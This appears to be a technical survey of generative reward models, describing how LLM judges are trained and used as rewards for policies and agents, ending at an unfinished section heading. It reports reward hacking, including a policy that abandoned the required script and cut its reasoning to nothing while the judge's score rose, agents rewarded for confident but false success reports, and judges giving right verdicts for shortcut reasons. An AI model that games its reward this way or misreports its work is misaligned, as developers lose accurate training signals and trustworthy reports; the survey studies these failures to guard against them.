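# Generative reward models: fine-tuned judge models as training signals for language-model agents

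## Judges, reward models and agents: the background

A generative reward model is a language model that assesses another model's output in writing and reaches a verdict, which serves as the reward in further training. Developers use such models for work that a simple program cannot grade, such as a piece of advice or a task that an AI system has carried out on the web. The model being trained is called the policy, and the model that assesses its outputs is called the judge. The judge's verdict may be a score, a pass or fail, or a choice between two outputs.

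A language model begins by learning to predict text, and developers then usually fine-tune it (train it further) on worked examples, which it learns to imitate. Someone has to supply those examples, and good ones run out, so training also needs a reward. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, attempts a task without a worked example to imitate. Something grades the attempt with a number, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make highly graded outputs more likely and poorly graded ones less likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) reduces the common algorithms to the product of the weight change that would make an output more likely and a number for how good the output was. That number is the policy's only information about quality, so the training depends heavily on how it is produced.

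### Where the reward comes from

The most reliable source of a training signal is a program that checks the answer. Unit tests can run a piece of code, and a short script can compare a mathematical result with the known solution. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that such checks need tasks with an accessible right answer, and that a pass or fail at the end doesn't show where a long solution went wrong.

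For everything else developers long relied on people. A labeller sees two outputs for the same task and picks the better one. Nobody can do this for every output of a long training run, so developers collect a stock of comparisons and train a second model to predict them. The classic design is the scalar reward model, a language model whose word-predicting output layer has given way to one that returns a single number. The link between those numbers and human choices is the Bradley-Terry formula. For a task $x$ and two outputs $y_1$ and $y_2$ with scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, the probability that a labeller prefers the first is

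$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any difference in scores to a value between 0 and 1. If the model scores one answer 2.0 and another 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and the formula gives a probability of about 0.82 that a person prefers the first. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's choice. This penalty is about 0.20 if the labeller picked the first answer and about 1.70 if they picked the second, in which case training moves the two scores closer together and eventually reverses their order.

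Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same probability, because only the difference between scores matters. A score of 2.0 means nothing on its own. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the model learns to reproduce comparisons but developers then use it to train a policy, and that this mismatch can produce a worse policy than the comparisons would justify.

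Another language model can also supply the reward, and much of the appeal is the lower cost. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a human preference label costs a dollar or more and one from a strong AI model costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while model labels have little noise but a lot of bias. Bias is the more serious problem in training, because random errors tend to cancel over thousands of updates, whereas a consistent error pushes the policy the same way every time.

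### From evaluating models to rewarding them

Researchers first used language-model judges to evaluate and compare chatbots. Older automatic metrics, which count words shared with a reference text, miss qualities such as coherence. Human raters notice these qualities but are slow and expensive. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) describe in *LLMs-as-Judges* how researchers replaced both the metrics and the raters with a prompted model that can adapt its criteria to the task and explain its decision. The prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench is typical. The judge must compare two answers, ignore their order and length, write a short explanation, and end with a marker for A, B or a tie.

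In that role the judge has no effect on the models it assesses. If it overrates long answers, the only harm is a somewhat inaccurate league table. Once the verdict becomes a reward, the policy adapts to it. Any feature that the judge overrates gets a little extra reward, so each update makes that feature more common. This can happen without any intent to cheat. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) adds that as the policy changes, its text moves further from the reward model's training data, so the reward model has to extrapolate.

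*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports this problem in an Indian-language model. Its developers trained a judge that reasons about two responses, then returns helpfulness scores and a ranking. The judge scored 88.3 on JudgeBench, a benchmark for judges, which is good by the usual standard. They then optimised a policy against it. On tasks that called for English, the share of answers in the right script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%, often because the policy copied the Indian-language source text. The judge also never saw the policy's hidden reasoning. When the developers rewarded the shortest reasoning, its average length fell from 6,020 characters to zero, and the judge's score still improved. They left this stage out of the model they released. The evidence is weakened because they had compared the judge with labels from other models and never with the preferences of Indian-language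 speakers, so nobody knows how good it was to begin with.

Static accuracy is how often a judge agrees with the correct labels on a fixed set of outputs, when no policy is being trained against that judge. The JudgeBench figure is an example. Reward hacking means that a policy earns high reward in a way that does not serve the intended goal. Over-optimisation means training a policy past the point where increases in the judge's score reflect increases in quality.

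### Choices in building a generative reward model

A judge writes text but a training algorithm needs a number, so every generative reward model includes a rule for converting one to the other. The rule can be a simple table. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge with 235 billion parameters is given an image, a question and the policy's response, and classifies the response as grounded in the image, partially grounded or not grounded. The training program converts these classes to scores of +2.0, +0.5 and −2.0, and adds half the score to the rest of the reward. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes a finer-grained method, which takes the logarithm of the probability that the judge assigned to the verdict in question. Output A gets −0.11 if the judge assigns 90% to "A" and −0.69 if it assigns 50%, so the reward is lower when the judge is less confident in the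 verdict.

The image judge is pointwise, meaning that it assesses one output at a time, while a pairwise judge compares two. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the general form of the pairwise judge, which takes in a task and two responses, writes out which criteria it is applying and how, and ends with a verdict from a fixed list that may include a tie. Comparison helps when two outputs are close in quality and an absolute score would be arbitrary. However, scoring eight outputs takes eight pointwise calls, while comparing every pair takes 28, or 56 if each pair appears in both orders to cancel the judge's bias towards one position. Pairwise results may also fail to produce a consistent ranking, because a judge can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A pointwise judge must hold a steady scale across very different tasks. Li and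 colleagues warn that a judge may give one output 5 and another 4 and then fail to prefer the first when it sees them together. For reinforcement learning, Liu and colleagues usually favour pointwise judges because the algorithms need one number per output.

A reasoning judge writes a rationale, the reasoning text that comes before its verdict, while a non-reasoning judge answers directly. Rationales are meant to help because checking a long argument takes intermediate steps, just as producing one does. In a comparison that Liu and colleagues reproduce, a scalar reward model and a generative one built on the same base model each picked the best of 32 solutions to competition mathematics problems. The scalar model's picks were right about 39% of the time and the generative model's 44.6%. Lambert, however, reports that generative reward models tend to score below scalar ones on reward-model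 benchmarks. The two findings probably differ because the tests do. Written working helps in tracing an algebra mistake but may help much less in predicting which of two chatty answers people will like. Rationales also take time and can run too long. When the developers of the Indian-language model capped their judge at 4,096 tokens (word pieces), its JudgeBench score fell from 88.3 to 83.7 because some of its responses never reached a verdict.

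A developer can prompt a general model to judge or train a model to do it. The prompt may include a rubric, a written list of criteria to apply to the output. A fine-tuned judge has had further training on examples of judging. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a gradual shift from prompting judges to training them to imitate good judgements, and then to training them with reinforcement learning. A common shortcut is distillation, in which a smaller model learns to reproduce a larger model's verdicts and often its rationales.

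### How verdicts change a policy

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is the most common reinforcement-learning method in this field. For each task, the policy produces a group of outputs and the judge scores them. The algorithm then makes outputs that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. PPO, an older method, trains an additional model to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves the memory that model would need. If every output in a group gets the same score, the policy learns nothing from that task.

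Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy without a scoring loop. It uses a fixed collection of pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected output, and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the model before training. A judge can label the pairs beforehand. Because the judge does not score new outputs during training, the policy has less opportunity to learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, although Lambert points out that DPO can over-optimise too.

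Both methods usually restrain how far the policy moves from the starting model, a distance measured by KL divergence. To estimate it, a training program samples outputs from the current policy and computes the ratio of each output's probability under that policy to its probability under the starting model. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio, and it is zero when the two models behave identically. In reinforcement learning, developers commonly subtract a multiple of it from the reward, so the policy benefits from moving away from the starting model only if the reward rises by more than this penalty. DPO builds a similar restraint into its objective. Many recent recipes for training reasoning models dropped the penalty, partly because, according to Lambert, program-checked rewards are harder to over-optimise, a reason that does not apply when a judge replaces the program.

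### Judging an agent's work

An agent is a language model that acts over many steps through tools, a browser, a computer or a code base. The model writes a tool request, a separate program carries it out and appends the result to the text, and the model continues from there. A trajectory is the full record of one run, with observations, reasoning, actions and the final answer.

Suppose someone asks an agent to book the cheapest refundable room in a city for two nights. After forty steps, the agent reports that it has booked a refundable room, but a screenshot from step 31 shows that it selected the non-refundable rate.

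A judge of a single answer receives the whole answer. Here the decisive evidence is one detail in a long record, and a judge that cannot process the whole record must work from a selection or a summary, which may leave out step 31. The detail is also in an image, so a judge that reads only text will miss it. A judge that handles images must find and read a line of small print, possibly after processing a screenshot for every earlier step, and the relevant part of the page may not have been on the screen.

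The agent's final message and reasoning are the most problematic evidence for the judge, because the policy that wrote them is the one the reward shapes. If the judge relies on them, training favours convincing reports, whether or not the agent completed the task. Human evaluators can be misled in the same way. Liu and colleagues describe work by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback made models more persuasive, and human evaluators accepted wrong answers more often. A failed run that the judge accepts as successful is called a false success. In reinforcement learning, a false success rewards the agent for whatever it did, as well as distorting the measured success rate.

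### Two questions for the evidence

Training can require so many verdicts that it matters whether a small fine-tuned judge can replace a large proprietary one. A run with 1,000 updates, each covering 64 tasks with eight outputs per task, needs 512,000 pointwise verdicts, which would cost about $5,000 at a cent each. A verdict on a long trajectory full of screenshots can cost far more than one on a paragraph. Lambert doubts that most developers need their own judge, since the leading models already get extensive training in judging, but he makes an exception for tasks that depend on private information. Liu and colleagues find that models that reason better also tend to judge better, which also counts against small models. A small judge may still be good enough because it specialises in one narrow job, which it can learn from a larger model's verdicts.

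The other question is whether a policy keeps getting better as optimisation raises its score from the judge. The judge's own score cannot answer this, so experimenters need a separate measure. They can use tasks with known answers or a reference judge, which is a stronger or separately trained model whose verdicts they treat as correct. Papers often call this model the gold-standard judge.

A judge that is accurate on recorded runs may still be a poor training signal. Two judges might each grade about 90% of recorded runs correctly, but one makes its mistakes more or less at random, while the other makes nearly all of them on runs that end with a confident report of success. An agent trained against the second judge can learn to earn reward by writing confident reports.

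## How a language model is trained to judge

Training a judge starts with a collection of judging problems, each with a task $x$, two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, and a label $l$ that marks the better answer. The judge reads the task and both answers, optionally writes a rationale $r$, and ends with a verdict $v$ that should match the label. Most collections give no guidance on what the rationale should contain, and training methods differ mainly in how they make up for this.

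### Training on examples

Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, compared several recipes on one base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters. The simplest recipe leaves out the rationale. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the token that names the better answer. The loss for one problem is

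$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{verdict}} = -\log \pi(l \mid x, y_1, y_2),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability under the judge. This recipe needs only labels, like a Bradley-Terry model, but it doesn't assume that each answer has a score of its own.

A judge that reasons first needs rationales to imitate. If developers have them, the loss gains a second term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale}} = -\log \pi(r \mid x, y_1, y_2) - \log \pi(l \mid x, y_1, y_2, r).$$

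The first term of the loss trains the judge to write the rationale, and the second trains it to give the labelled verdict after the rationale. A rationale can be hundreds of tokens long and a verdict only one, so most of the loss concerns how the rationale is worded.

Developers can get rationales by showing a model the correct label and asking it to justify that choice. In the Self-Taught Reasoner method (STaR), the judge instead writes its own rationales without seeing the label. Developers discard those that end in the wrong verdict, train the judge on the rest, and repeat. With this method, the judge learns nothing from problems it never gets right.

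STaR also throws away the failures, which contain information too. Mahan and colleagues therefore added a variant that pairs a rationale and verdict that were right, $(r^+, v^+)$, with a rationale and verdict on the same problem that were wrong, $(r^-, v^-)$. They then applied DPO, the preference method that developers otherwise use on policies:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(r^+, v^+ \mid x, y_1, y_2)}{\pi_0(r^+, v^+ \mid x, y_1, y_2)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(r^-, v^- \mid x, y_1, y_2)}{\pi_0(r^-, v^- \mid x, y_1, y_2)}\right).$$

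Here $\pi_0$ is the judge before this stage, and $\beta$ controls how far the new judge may move from it. The loss falls as the judge becomes more likely to write the successful rationale and less likely to write the failed one.

The first comparison used UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 pairs of general assistant answers. On held-out pairs, the Bradley-Terry model, the judge trained only on verdict tokens and the STaR judge with DPO all scored between 73% and 74%. The base model, prompted to reason but not trained, scored about 68%. STaR trained only on the model's successes did no better, at 67.4%, probably because imitating its own successes mostly teaches a model to do what it already did. On RewardBench, a benchmark of chat, safety and reasoning pairs from other sources, the DPO version scored 81.9%, compared with 78.9% for the verdict-only judge and 77.8% for the prompted base model.

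The gaps were much larger when Mahan and colleagues trained on UltraInteract, which covers only mathematics, code and logic. On held-out UltraInteract pairs, the Bradley-Terry model scored about 94% and the DPO judge 90.2%. On RewardBench's reasoning problems, the Bradley-Terry model did worse than chance, while the DPO judge scored 87.2%. The verdict-only judge scored 70.8%, below the untrained model's 76.6%. The paper's abstract reports an advantage of up to 45% over Bradley-Terry models on unfamiliar tasks, which probably reflects the Bradley-Terry model's poor result here. After training on the broader UltraFeedback dataset, the lead over the Bradley-Terry model on unfamiliar tasks was only a few points.

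### Borrowed rationales

Distillation, or training the judge on a stronger model's rationales, at first made the judge worse in Mahan and colleagues' experiments. When they trained the Llama judge entirely on GPT-4's rationales, it scored 62.6% on UltraFeedback and 70.5% on RewardBench, below the untrained model on both. They suggest that GPT-4's text is too unlike the small model's own, so the judge can reproduce it on familiar problems but writes something different from anything it saw in training when the problems are new. They then used GPT-4's rationales for the first round only and the judge's own successful rationales for two more, which raised the scores to 71.7% and 78.3%.

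Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, had more success. They gave the proprietary models o3 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet the correct label and asked for a structured justification, then trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on about 8,700 of the results. It averaged 79.2% over three benchmarks. Training on the verdicts alone gave 76.6% with the same examples and 77.4% with the full dataset. Most of that advantage comes from one benchmark, RMB. On RewardBench, the verdict-only judge trained on the full dataset scored higher, 90.9% to 89.0%. A larger base model may also learn more easily from a strong model's rationales than Mahan and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter judge did.

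Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *GRAM-R²*, used a separate model to produce rationales by the million. They trained it only to explain a given label, using about 40,500 human-labelled examples with rationales. This model then wrote rationales for a million labelled pairs that had none, and the researchers trained the first version of the judge on the results. In each of three further rounds, the judge labelled 500,000 new pairs, the explaining model wrote rationales for those labels, and the researchers trained the judge on the enlarged collection.

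For each label, the explaining model writes several candidate rationales $z$, and a formula selects among them:

$$\text{Score}(z) = -\frac{\log \pi_\psi(z \mid x, y_1, y_2, l)}{\log \pi_\psi(z)}.$$

The numerator measures how likely the rationale is given this particular problem, and the denominator measures how likely it is with no problem given. If the log-probabilities are −50 and −100, the score is −0.5. A stock phrase that is nearly as likely without the problem, with log-probabilities of −50 and −60, gets a lower score of −0.83 and is rejected. The formula filters out boilerplate, but it can't detect a wrong label, because the explaining model will write a rationale for whichever answer is labeled better. To limit such errors, the developers took a majority vote over several of the judge's predictions and dropped low-confidence labels. If the judge makes the same error consistently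 and with high confidence, the wrong label passes both filters and enters the training data with a rationale supporting it.

### Reinforcement learning on correct verdicts

By 2025 several groups had turned to training judges with reinforcement learning, which needs no example rationales. The judge writes a rationale and a verdict, and a program sets its reward by comparing the verdict with the label. Training makes any rationale that leads to the right verdict more likely.

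*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) uses the simplest version, training the judge with GRPO and a reward of +1 for choosing the labelled answer and −1 otherwise. Suppose the judge writes four rationales for one problem and three reach the right verdict. The rewards are +1, +1, +1 and −1, with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87. GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, which gives each successful rationale a weight of +0.58 and the failed one −1.73. On easy problems, therefore, a rare failure gets a larger weight than each success. Rewards of 1 and 0 would produce the same weights.

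The base models already wrote long chains of reasoning because their makers had distilled them from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. To find out what the reasoning contributed, the developers also trained DirectJudge, which used the same data and base models but gave verdicts without reasoning. At 32 billion parameters, the reasoning judge scored 98.3% on RewardBench's reasoning problems, compared with 90.9% for DirectJudge. On the hard chat problems, the reasoning judge scored 81.1% and DirectJudge 85.1%, so reasoning may slightly hurt performance on chat. Their overall scores were 91.2% and 90.4%, respectively.

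Chen and colleagues instruct their judge to classify the problem first. For mathematics, code and similar work, the judge then solves the problem itself and compares both answers with its own solution. For chat, it writes a rubric, weights the criteria, and assesses the answers against them. Training begins with the distilled rationales and continues with the same +1 or −1 reward.

On RewardBench, the paper's base model scored 85.8%. Reinforcement learning alone raised the score to 89.5%, adding instructions to write rubrics raised it to 90.1%, and adding the classification step raised it to 90.8%. Starting from distilled rationales brought it to 91.4%. Reinforcement learning alone therefore accounts for about two thirds of the improvement and distillation for about a tenth, although the paper concludes that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient. Distillation had a clearer effect on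 stability, since without it the reward dropped sharply near the end of training. It also seems to improve the rubrics. When asked to compare two lists of symptoms of sickle-cell disease, the judge without distillation rewarded relevance and tidy organisation. The full version put 40% of the weight on accuracy and identified symptoms in the tidier list that are not typical of the disease.

### Self-written principles and repeated judgements

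Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, developed a related judge, DeepSeek-GRM, which can score one answer or several at once, each from 1 to 10. Before scoring, it writes principles for each problem, which work much like a rubric. A preliminary test showed why the principles needed training. When GPT-4o wrote its own principles, its accuracy on RewardBench's hard chat problems barely changed, from 76.1% to 75.9%. With only the principles that had led to correct scores, its accuracy rose to 77.8%. Gemma-2-27B, the smaller model underlying DeepSeek-GRM, scored 59.1% without principles, 64.0% with its own and 68.0% with the selected ones.

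Training has two stages. The judge first writes several assessments of each problem, and the developers discard the wrong ones, along with any problem on which every attempt was right. For problems the judge rarely solves, they add the correct answer to the prompt as a hint. With the hint, the judge sometimes skipped the analysis and just endorsed the answer, especially on reasoning tasks. Any method that shows a model the correct answer and has it write a justification shares this weakness, including the distillation in *RM-R1* and the explaining model in *GRAM-R²*.

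The judge then goes through reinforcement learning, where it receives a reward of +1 if it gives the best answer the highest score and −1 otherwise. When there is only one answer to judge, the score must match the label exactly to earn the +1. A strong KL penalty keeps the output in the right format. Ablations suggest that this stage can make up for a missing first stage. A judge with only general instruction training rose from 66.1% to 68.7% after reinforcement learning, close to the full recipe's 69.9%. Removing self-written principles from the full recipe lowered its result to 67.5%.

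Because the judge writes different principles each time, developers can run it repeatedly and add up the scores. If three runs give one answer 7, 8 and 6 and another 7, 6 and 6, the totals are 21 and 19, although the first or third run alone would have tied them. With eight runs, average accuracy over the benchmarks rose from 67.9% to 70.6%, and 32 runs added only 0.4 points more. Accuracy with 32 runs reached 72.8% when a second model, trained to predict whether an assessment is correct, discarded the half it rated lowest before the scores were added. Each extra run takes as much compute as the first, so repeated judging takes a lot of compute if the verdicts are used as rewards in a long training run.

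### Position bias

Many pairwise judges change their verdict when the same two answers appear in the opposite order. This position bias can develop or persist during training because rewarding each verdict separately does little to discourage it.

In an example from Mahan and colleagues, a user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. One answer is "Dolphin and shark." The other lists sharks, whales and dolphins as common ocean animals. The first is better because it gives the two species the user asked for. The prompted base model chose the longer list for its detail, while the DPO-trained judge identified that it named three species.

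Suppose a judge in training sees this pair in both orders. When the short answer comes first, the judge writes that the user wanted two species and that the first answer is better because only it gives two. When the list comes first, the judge writes that the first answer is more informative and chooses it. Each rationale sounds reasonable, but the judge chose whichever answer came first both times. If each correct verdict earns a reward of 1, the judge gets 1 for the first verdict and 0 for the second.

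*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed the rule so that the judge gets a reward of 1 only if it is right in both orders. The judge in the example now gets 0. A judge that always chooses the first position would average 0.5 under the simple rule and 0 under the stricter one. A judge that guesses at random would drop from 0.5 to 0.25, while one that reads the answers carefully would lose little. The training program puts both orders of each pair in the same batch so that it can apply the rule.

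Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a pointwise judge, which can't have this bias because it sees one answer at a time. Training such a judge normally requires answers with correct scores, which people find much harder to supply than comparisons. They used the same labelled pairs instead. The judge scores each answer from 0 to 10 in a separate prompt, and it receives a reward of 1 if the better answer gets the higher score and 0 otherwise. The reward for one score therefore depends on the other, so a sensible 8 for the better answer earns nothing if the worse answer got a 9.

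The table gives their results on PPE Correctness, a set of answer pairs whose correctness a program can check. All the judges have eight billion parameters.

| Judge | Right in the original order | Right in both orders | Verdict flips or ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, before training | 54.7% | 30.2% | 44.1% |
| Pairwise, each pair seen in one order | 58.3% | 38.3% | 36.7% |
| Pairwise, each pair seen in both orders | 59.2% | 39.1% | 36.8% |
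| Pairwise, reward only if right in both orders | 58.4% | 43.9% | 28.7% |
| Pointwise, before training | – | 42.9% | 25.1% |
| Pointwise, after training | – | 53.8% | 9.4% |

A judge that guessed at random would be right in both orders on 25% of pairs and change its verdict when the order was swapped on 50%, so the untrained pairwise judge was not much better than chance. Showing the judge both orders barely helped until the reward depended on its verdicts in both. Even then, some of the gain in consistency came from pairs that the judge got wrong in both orders, whose share rose, by subtraction, from about 24% to 27%. Accuracy in the original order hardly changed, so measuring only that would have missed the effect.

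The pointwise judge did best, though ties remained a problem. Its advantage shrank as the models got larger. At 70 billion parameters, it judged 65.0% of these pairs correctly, compared with 61.2% for a pairwise judge trained on both orders, and both scored 60.0% on JudgeBench.

Whitehouse and colleagues also tried a penalty for wrong verdicts and report slightly worse results, including a drop from 48.3% to 42.0% on FollowBenchEval, a benchmark of 205 pairs. If they used the standard form of GRPO, which rescales rewards within each group, the penalty should have barely affected training. Much of that drop may then be chance, which is a reason to be careful with small differences between recipes throughout this literature.

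### Where the labels come from

All of these methods treat the label as the truth, so the judge inherits whatever the labels leave out or get wrong.

Human comparisons are the most direct evidence of what people want, but people disagree. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, had three annotators compare each of 350 pairs of creative-writing answers and kept the 207 pairs on which the annotators agreed. If only one annotator had labeled the other 143, the labels would have depended partly on who that annotator was. Removing such pairs gives cleaner data, but the judge is then not trained on close cases.

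Using questions with checkable answers avoids disagreement over which answer is better. For *Reward Reasoning Model*, the developers took questions with known solutions, had small models answer each one several times, and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. About 180,000 of the 420,000 training pairs came from such questions. The label depends only on the final result, so a correct answer reached through faulty steps still counts as the better one. Small models' mistakes may also be easier to spot than those of the policy the judge will later assess.

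A larger model can label anything at low cost. In the same project, GPT-4o chose the better answer in 80,000 pairs. A judge trained on those choices is rewarded for agreeing with GPT-4o even when GPT-4o is wrong. The same applies to UltraFeedback, whose labels came from an AI model. The 74% that Mahan and colleagues report on held-out UltraFeedback pairs measures agreement with that model, although they write of aligning the judge with users' choices.

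Developers can also construct pairs so that the label is known in advance. The 22,000 pairs for *J1* consist of 5,000 from mathematics and 17,000 from real chatbot requests. For each chat request, a model wrote a distorted version of the request and answered that, and its answer became the worse one in the pair. This teaches the judge to notice when an answer doesn't fit the request, but teaches it less about choosing between two answers that both fit. Consistent with this, training raised the 70-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 65.7% to 72.9% on checkable pairs, but only from 65.9% to 66.3% on pairs that people had voted on.

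### Right verdicts with wrong rationales

A pairwise judge has only two possible verdicts, so it can easily be right for a bad reason, whereas a badly flawed argument in mathematics seldom reaches the right number. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* measured how often this happens by comparing judges' rationales with human-written critiques of the same pairs. The rationale was flawed in 26% of correct verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 44% from a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge. Wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed rationales.

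In an example from Wang, Liu and colleagues, a user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, each within a limit of 100, which the annotator took to mean characters. The annotator preferred the second answer because the first broke the limit and never named the product. OpenAI's o3 reached the same verdict after checking both points. The smaller o3-mini also chose the second answer, but its reasons were the emojis and a heading describing the text as under 100 characters. It mentioned none of the annotator's points. It would probably have reached the same verdict even if the heading had been false.

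Rewarding a judge only for its verdict makes its rationales worse. Wang and colleagues broke human explanations into separate points and measured what share of them a judge's rationale covered. Verdict-only training lowered that share from 25.1% to 21.1% for a 30-billion-parameter judge, and from 23.9% to 16.8% on creative writing. The proportion of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. Checking an answer in detail takes many tokens, and training doesn't reinforce it when the judge earns the same reward without it. The paper calls this "deceptive alignment", a term usually used for a model that hides its aims from its developers. Nothing in the experiment suggests hidden aims, and a learned shortcut explains the results.

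### Training the rationale as well as the verdict

The recipes of 2026 add a reward for the rationale. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, the judge's reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the output has the wrong format,} \\ 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong,} \\ 1 + \lambda m & \text{if the verdict is right,} \end{cases}$$

where $m$ is 1 if the rationale's main points sufficiently match those of a human critique and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is a weight between 0 and 1. Another model, GPT-5 mini, does the matching. The developers first tried asking a model directly whether a rationale was sound. On 49 examples that they had checked by hand, GPT-5 mini was right 49% of the time on that question and 86% of the time when it compared the rationale with a human critique. The sample is small, but the gap is large. It is evidently much easier to see whether two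 critiques agree than to assess one alone.

Few datasets include written critiques, so the developers trained a scalar model on the examples that had them to predict the rationale reward, and used its predictions for the rest. They had to keep updating this model during training because its accuracy declined as the judge's writing changed. Using the rationale reward only where critiques existed worked worse than not using it at all.

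The rationale reward helps, but less than the paper states. The paper reports that the 7-billion-parameter judge averages 64.8% over seven benchmarks, against 61.6% for the same recipe without the rationale reward. But the seven scores it lists for the full recipe average 63.4%, so the gain is about 1.9 points, not 3.2. Adding the reward improved the judge on every benchmark and made each training step take 26% longer.

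Wang and colleagues use a stricter reward that multiplies the rationale score by the verdict score, so a correct verdict with no matching reasons earns no reward. When they rewarded the rationale alone, the judge learned to write good reasons and then give verdicts that contradicted them. The rationale score also depends on order, which rewards the judge for putting the most important reasons first. If a human list has four points and the judge gives three reasons, of which the first and third match, the score is $(1 + \tfrac{2}{3})/4 \approx 0.42$. With the two matching reasons first, it would be 0.5.

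With both rewards, the share of human points that the judge covered rose to 37.2%. On creative writing it reached only 25.3%, compared with 23.9% before any training, so the method mainly prevented a decline there. A 14-billion-parameter judge trained this way scored 79.1% on JudgeBench, compared with 70.0% for verdict-only training. Under both this method and the previous one, a judge gets no credit for a valid point that the human annotator didn't think of.

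Other projects try to reduce the need for human critiques. *R-Align* (2026) rewards the judge only if its verdict is right and its rationale agrees with a reference judgement. Its developers used Gemini 3 Pro to check that agreement on benchmarks but found it far too expensive for training, so they used a smaller model there. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses human critiques to train two helper models, one that writes a rubric for each new problem and one that verifies the judge's critique. The rubric model is given neither the human critique nor the correct label, so it can write rubrics for problems that have no human critique.

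*Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai et al., 2026) uses no reference explanations. Its method, DeCert, breaks a rationale into separate claims and gives the rationale three scores between 0 and 1. Soundness measures whether the evidence supports the claims and whether each conclusion follows from its premises. Coverage measures how many of the important differences between the answers the rationale addresses. Another model lists these differences without seeing the rationale. Decision support measures whether the verified claims are enough to justify the verdict. The quality $Q$ is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so a high score on one can't make up for a very low score on another. A rationale with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 has a $Q$ of 0.43, while their average is 0.63.

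The developers sampled eight judgements per problem, three from GPT-4o and five from Qwen3-8B, and ranked them by

$$Q_{\text{total}} = \frac{O + \lambda Q}{1 + \lambda}, \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1,$$

where $O$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Because $\lambda$ is below 1, a correct verdict always outranks a wrong one, however good the argument for the wrong one is. The best judgements served as examples to imitate, and pairs of better and worse judgements then served for DPO. About 3,000 of the 8,000 pairs came from problems on which all eight verdicts were right. Verdict-only training learns nothing from these, but here the better rationale still wins. Adding such pairs to verdict-only training raised the share of problems that the judge got right in both orders from 46.7% to 52.9% on RM-Bench, a benchmark of subtle differences between answers.

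The full recipe also reduced position bias, although the judge never saw a pair in both orders during training. On the test set of HelpSteer3, a collection of human comparisons, the share of pairs that an eight-billion-parameter Llama judge got right in both orders rose from 45.2% to 60.0%. Its accuracy in the original order rose less, from 63.9% to 73.0%. A plausible reason is that a judge that has to cite evidence from the answers relies less on their order.

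Sun and colleagues tested whether the rationales depend on that evidence by changing an important point in one answer from each of about 1,000 pairs. The Llama judge updated its assessment of that point in 64.5% of cases before training and 88.9% afterwards. In the other 11.1%, the trained judge repeated a claim that the edit had made false. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't show that the rationale reflects how the judge reaches its verdict.

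## How a verdict becomes a training signal

The training program extracts the verdict from the judge's text, converts it into a number or a ranking, and discards the rest, so the judge's rationale never reaches the policy.

### Reading a score from text

The crudest method searches the judge's text for a fixed label. NVIDIA's *LLM-as-Judge*, a tutorial for the company's training toolkit, trains a model to stop refusing harmless requests, such as how to kill a Linux process. The judge ends with a label for "complied" or "refused", and the program gives a reward of 1.0 or 0.0 based on the first label it finds. If it finds neither, or if the call to the judge fails, the reward is 0.5. The program may misread the verdict if the judge mentions both labels before deciding, and an answer that confuses the judge into giving no verdict gets a higher reward than a plain refusal. *OpenWebRL* (Yang,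 Wu and colleagues, 2026), which trains agents on live websites, instead gives unreadable verdicts a reward of 0 and can drop a run from the update if the judge times out.

Judges that score from 0 to 9 have another problem, which is that many outputs in a group get the same score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, separate them with the expected score,

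$$s = \sum_{x=0}^{9} x \, p(x),$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability that the judge assigns to the score $x$, rescaled so that the ten probabilities add up to 1. Suppose 7 is the most likely score for two answers, but the judge puts the other 40% on 8 for one answer and on 6 for the other. Their expected scores are 7.4 and 6.6, so the tie disappears.

A reasoning judge assigns these probabilities after writing its rationale. The expected score therefore reflects uncertainty about which number fits that rationale, but not the chance that a different rationale would have led to a different score. Averaging also hides some uncertainty, since a judge that splits its probability evenly between 1 and 9 gives the same expected score as one that puts all of it on 5.

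### Turning comparisons into rewards

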